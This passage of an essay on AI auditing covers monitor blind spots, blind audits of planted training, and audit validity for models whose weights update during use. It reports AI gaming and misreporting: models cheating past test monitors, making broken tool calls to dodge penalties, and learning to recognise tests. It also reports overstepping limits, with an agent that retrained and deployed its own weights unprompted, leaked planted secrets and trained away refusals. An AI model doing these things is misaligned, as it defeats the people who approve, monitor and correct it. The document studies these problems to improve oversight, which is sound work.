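Now suppose that one habit in five takes a form that none of the tests can detect, and that each test detects each of the other habits 75 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is still 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent, but after n tests m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ, which never falls below 0.2.

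| Clean tests | Chance the habit remains, independent tests | Chance the habit remains, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 16.7% |

With the blind spot, more tests of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 16.7 per cent. A detection rate of 60 per cent is also generous, since it is close to the best average results on AuditBench. The rate for the models that were hardest to expose there was 22.2 per cent, and at that rate one clean test would only lower the probability from 50 to 44 per cent.

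Training can shift a model's bad behaviour into forms that a monitor can't detect. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic task, the monitor could detect only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor flagged, that form disappeared, but the model cheated in about 26 per cent of attempts by removing a rule from the test instead. Running the monitor again would have found no cheating. So if the company uses a test to train the habit out of its agent, it needs a different test to check whether the training worked.

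Different kinds of test should help, but only if they miss different things. Suppose a prompting test and a relearning test each miss 40 per cent of planted habits. Together they will miss about 16 per cent if their misses are independent, but if they miss 35 per cent together, the second test adds very little to the first. An auditor can measure this overlap only on models where someone else knows which habits were planted.

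### Planted experiences and blind auditors

To find out when silence means removal, one team could plant experiences in a set of models, and another could audit them without knowing which had received what treatment. For each experience, the first team would prepare models that:

- never trained on it;
- trained on it, then on a large amount of other material;
- trained on it in a form that only an unusual cue should retrieve;
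- trained on it, then learned to withhold it;
- trained on it in confined weights, which the team then deleted.

A coin toss would decide the details of each experience. For example, it might determine whether a session puts a customer's backup on disk 7 or disk 9, or whether it teaches an agent to delete the oldest backup or the largest. The auditors could prompt the models, read their weights and retrain copies, but could not see the training data. They would say which explanation they thought applied and guess the result of each toss.

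This turns Deeb and Roger's definition of removal into a practical test. If the weights hold nothing about the toss, no method can guess it correctly more than half the time on average. With 100 independent tosses, luck would produce 60 or more correct guesses only about 3 per cent of the time. The models that never trained on the experience would reveal any leaks in the experiment. The models trained to withhold it would show how often the auditors miss stored information, provided the team had preserved that information, for example by freezing the layers that store it.

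If the auditors could guess the tosses for the withholding models but not for those with deleted weights, that would be good evidence that deletion had removed the experience. If they failed on both, their methods would be too weak to show whether the experience was gone. The models later trained on other material would be the most informative, since nobody knows in advance how much of an experience ordinary further training erases.

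## Does an audit stay valid when the weights change in use?

The weights of models with planted experiences would stay the same until the auditors had finished. The company's coding agent also stays the same for a month at a time, between rounds of fine-tuning. If the company instead updated it every night from that day's sessions, an auditor who spent a week on it would be reporting on weights that the company had already replaced several times.

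### What an audit refers to

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that freezing matters because it ensures that users get the same model the evaluators tested. Many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model, as Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026).

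A lasting update affects each kind of evidence differently:

- A test report describes the version that the auditor tested. Applying it to the next version is a prediction, which may be wrong.
- A sign-off permits the use of one version. After an update, the company is running something that nobody has approved.
- A comparison needs both versions. If the company overwrites the old weights, there is no weight difference left to read, and an adapter trained to describe changes to one base model may not work on its successor.

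A log of the agent's actions stays accurate, because later training cannot change what the agent did.

The Oxford post describes hypothetical cases in which an evaluation could go out of date without anyone attacking the model. Users of a coding assistant sometimes object when it refuses a request, and some of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less, including when it should refuse. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Experiments have since shown that training during use can remove refusals.

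### Products that learn from use

As of late November 2026, no major developer appears to sell a flagship model whose weights change while customers use it. In January, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that companies freeze the weights of their leading models at deployment, and that Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database. OpenAI was still releasing separate versions in November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A version name is only weak evidence that the weights behind it never change, since developers disclose little about how often they update them.

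The coding company Cursor comes closest to continual learning in a commercial product. It trains its Composer model on real users' interactions, and Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor said in March 2026 it could ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint is still a fixed set of weights, which Cursor tests before release. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid penalties, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An auditor would need to catch behaviours like these soon after the model learned them.

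Other companies may soon do the same with their own models. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that the start-up Trajectory had opened a platform that automatically retrains customers' open models using feedback from their work. Google Research has proposed a scheduled "sleep" phase that moves what a model learned in use into new low-rank components, then trains the model on examples it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the proposal as published research that may or may not reach a product.

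### Turning sessions into weights

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for a model to learn from its own use without human labels or a numerical reward. The method has two stages, which the developer repeats.

In the extraction stage, the model reads records of its past sessions one at a time and writes notes on what they teach. When it reads session i, it also sees the notes from earlier sessions, eᵢ₋₁. It adds its new notes e′ᵢ to the end:

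eᵢ = [eᵢ₋₁; e′ᵢ]

Dong and colleagues repeat this ten times with different random seeds to get ten sets of notes.

In the consolidation stage, they train the model to behave without the notes as it would have behaved with them. They take the opening part of a recorded session, up to a point where the model has to respond, and let the model write a response. A frozen copy of the original model, with one set of notes added to its input, acts as the teacher. At each token, the loss is

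Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

where P(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to token v, and Q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose a full disk leaves the coding agent with two options, and the notes recommend deleting old backups. The teacher gives "delete" a probability of 0.9 and "ask" 0.1, while the model in training gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 1.36. If training moves the model to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.31, and it reaches zero when the two agree. The agent then has the habit without needing the notes.

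The developer then deploys the updated model, collects new sessions and starts again. Dong and colleagues tried this on two simple text games whose rules the model had to discover, using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Success rates rose over successive rounds. In one game, responses had shrunk to about 70 per cent of their original length by the third round. The models kept their ability to follow unrelated instructions.

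An auditor can read the notes before the weights change, and could also run the old model with the notes in its input to preview what the new one will do. The preview would be imperfect, because the trained models did better than the old ones with notes in their input, so the training sessions had taught them something more. The method doesn't check whether the notes are correct, and deleting a bad note after training leaves its effect in the weights.

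### Changing weights inside their rounding cells

Some developers release models in a compressed 4-bit form, which rounds each weight to one of 16 codes and gives each block of weights a shared scale. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this rounding in *In-Cell Learning* to update a model without changing its released file.

As a simplified example, suppose the scale is 0.1 and a weight's code is 3, so its stored value is 0.3. Any number between 0.25 and 0.35 would round to the same code. This range is the weight's cell. Liu and colleagues keep the codes and scales fixed and let the weight that the model actually uses move within the cell:

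weight in use = ŵ + M tanh(s·u)

Here ŵ is the stored value, M is the largest movement allowed, s is a constant, and u is the weight's entry in a trained low-rank matrix. If ŵ is 0.3, M is 0.04 and s·u is 1, the weight in use is 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.76, or about 0.33. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot move the weight by more than M, so the weight stays in its cell.

Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights with the original scales gives back the original codes, as long as the computer stores numbers precisely enough. They also checked every weight they had constrained, up to 24 billion in one model, and found exceptions only in two long runs, where one weight out of 1.4 billion rounded to a different code. The updates taught published Qwen3 and Gemma models between 83 and 99 per cent of a collection of real facts. Each update is a separate file, and subtracting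 it restores the published weights exactly.

This guarantee covers the file, but an auditor cares more about the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model. In one series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell by 8.2 points after the first update, although every code was still the same. They acknowledge that an ordinary adapter kept in its own file also leaves the released file untouched. The main advantage they report over such an adapter is that their method does less damage to the model's general abilities.

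Repeated updates also use up the room inside the cells. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues estimate that all the updates together can teach it only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the first update alone. To make more room, the developer has to round the updated weights into a new file, which Liu and colleagues treat as a new major version. Rounding lowered average test scores by about 0.8 points, and the drop was as large when 1.2 per cent of the codes changed as when 34.6 per cent did.

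The paper leaves open whether the method could change a model's behaviour as well as teach it facts, and whether a model that learns about a programming library this way can use it to write programs that run.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In both of these methods, the operator decides when to train. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system in which an agent made that decision. The company used two copies of an open version of Alibaba's Qwen, one to run a coding agent and the other to run an application that the agent maintained. The application had to translate plain English into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

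Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It decided the model was at fault, fine-tuned it, and replaced the weights used by both the application and future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

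Irregular also tested what else such an update could change. It planted six invented secrets in the fine-tuning data. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the new model reproduced three of them without access to the original data. These were an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors, then asked the agent to fix an application that refused too often. The agent wrote a program to generate training examples containing the competitors' names, and training on them removed the refusals.

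Neither an audit of the application before the repair nor an audit of the agent would have caught either change. Irregular argues that permission to train and permission to deploy may each be reasonable, but that together they allow lasting changes nobody has separately approved.

Some models can also change their weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly. Its best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no other group had replicated the result by 26 November. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

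### Which updates are easier to audit

Three properties of an update make a large difference to an auditor. A bounded update can move the model only a limited distance from the version that evaluators tested, whereas unbounded updates can accumulate indefinitely. A legible update is one that people can read, such as a written note, while an inscrutable one exists only as changed numbers. An update may also affect one user's agent or every agent that shares the same memory or weights. All three are matters of degree, and one system can do well on some and badly on others:

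| System | Limit on the change | Can people read it? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written lessons, as in the simulated bank | Weights fixed, but lessons can accumulate | Yes | Every agent that uses the store |
| Online Experiential Learning | No overall limit across rounds | The notes, but not the new weights | Every user of the new model |
| In-Cell Learning | Each weight stays in its cell | No | Whoever runs the update file |
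| Irregular's agent | None | The training data, if someone keeps them | The application and the agent |

If an agent keeps new experience in text, an auditor can see what the agent retained, a filter can remove dangerous material, and the company can restore the tested agent by deleting the text. DeChant wanted memories to be readable and detachable for similar reasons. This matters more when agents share memories, because a harmful goal or false lesson in one agent's memory could spread to others.

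However, storing what an agent learns as text does not by itself keep an audit valid. An agent with six months of notes may behave differently from the same agent with none, and evaluators would struggle to invent a realistic history of that length before release. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on what it had learned, including its goals, by copying a few files, without stealing weights.

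Weight updates may still be necessary for difficult work. Models handle many interrelated details in their input poorly, and a mathematician or cancer researcher builds up a large body of connected ideas over years. It is also hard to choose what to write down, since the useful lesson from a failure may not be obvious at the time. Dong and colleagues found that improvement from notes alone levelled off as the notes filled the model's input, and that training on the notes improved performance further. This gives the argument some support, but the evidence comes from small models playing simple games. If weight updates prove much more effective than notes, competition may push developers towards them. A company could limit the risk by letting an agent that updates its weights learn only inside the company, and releasing fixed versions after testing them.

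### Repeating the audit

If a model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, auditing every version means 1,752 audits a year, and an audit that takes a week finishes about 34 versions late. A company could run quick automatic tests on every version and a full audit less often. Cursor seems to do something like the quick testing, since *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that the company runs a set of tests on each checkpoint before shipping it.

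Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a weekly test wrongly reports a problem 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. "Anytime-valid" statistics control the total error rate however often someone checks. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies them to agents that modify themselves around a frozen base model. The runs it reports did not fine-tune any weights, so they provide little evidence about the updates discussed here.

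The Oxford post also warns that if the system learns from everything it does, it will learn from the audit, and may get better at passing tests without becoming safer. The company would have to keep test sessions out of the training data, or let auditors test a copy and then delete it.

The distance the weights have moved can be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Repeating the audit only when the weights have moved past a set limit, as the Oxford post suggests, might save work but could miss a change like this. Comparing the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts would be more informative, though it could miss a habit that none of the prompts triggers.

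### Saving versions and reversing updates

After an incident, an auditor can use saved versions to find when the behavior first appeared. If the coding agent deletes a backup in November and did not have the habit in January, the auditor can test the version halfway between, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eleven tests are enough to search 1,752 versions, as long as the habit persists once it appears and the test is reliable. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving every version for a year would require about 28 terabytes. Adapters are far smaller, but a company that trains one for each customer would have many more of them to save.

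The company can undo an update by removing an adapter, subtracting an in-cell file or returning to an old checkpoint. This works best for the latest update, because later updates may depend on earlier ones. In Online Experiential Learning, the updated model also produces the sessions that the next round learns from, so removing one round's weight change would leave its influence on the next round's notes. Undoing an update also can't make an API key secret again once the model has revealed it.

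Preventing a bad update is better than reversing it. The company could hold back each night's training until a monitor had checked the sessions, and leave out any it rejected. The main drawbacks are delay and the loss of some useful lessons.

### A signed record of every change

To use saved versions as evidence, an auditor has to know which one was running at the time. For each update, the company could record:

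- a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does) of the weights before and after;
- the training data, settings and software, with their own hashes;
- who or what started the training, and who approved the result;
- the test results for the new version, and when it went into use.

Someone outside the training system would sign each entry, and each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so nobody could change or remove an old entry without detection. The servers could then refuse to load weights without a valid signature. This would have stopped Irregular's agent from deploying its replacement, unless the agent also had access to the signing key.

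Hashing even a large model takes little compute. Keeping the training data takes more resources, and the data may contain customers' private files. The company could keep only the hashes of some sessions, but then an auditor could not read those sessions or repeat the training. Even a complete record would show only how the new weights came about, so the auditor would still need to test them.

### Predicting the versions in between

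Suppose the company updates its agent every night and audits it every 30 nights. If the habit of deleting backups appears at a random time and disappears five nights later, there is only a 17 per cent chance that an audit falls within those five nights. If the test detects the habit 60 per cent of the time, the chance of finding it drops to 10 per cent. Periodic audits are therefore enough only if behaviour changes slowly or if auditors can predict what happens between audits.

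*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It simulated 127 "lives" of small language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Each model worked on shopping or customer-service tasks during the day, and at night it trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. One judge counted polite remarks after a failure as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training. A more careful judge kept four out of five models close to the performance of the best possible training for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged themselves. The early collapses happened too fast for a weekly audit to catch in time, and a two-week trial would have missed the slow decline.

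The training data were more informative. Across 97 of the shopping lives, each lasting 14 days, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to do worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81). A record of those lessons might help to predict how a model will change between audits. But Kongsilp could calculate the share only because the simulation showed which attempts had really failed. In the customer-service tasks, 80 per cent of the lessons accepted by the careful judge were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models were also very small and the users were simulated, and a larger model might change more gradually.

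To test this directly, experimenters could save every nightly version of an agent for a year and let auditors examine only every thirtieth. For each version in between, the auditors would predict how often it deletes a backup, reveals a planted secret or refuses a harmful request, and give a range that should contain the true rate 90 per cent of the time. Another team would then measure the rates in all the versions. On randomly chosen nights, the experimenters would add sessions that teach the agent a bad habit, without telling the auditors which nights.

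The auditors would make one set of predictions from the audited versions alone and another from those versions and the training records. Periodic audits would be reliable for that kind of agent if the ranges in the first set were narrow enough to be useful and contained about 90 per cent of the true rates, including after the nights with planted sessions. If only the second set did that well, the company would need to keep its training records and make them available to auditors. If neither did, a company that wanted a valid audit would have to test each version before using it, or stop changing the weights in use.
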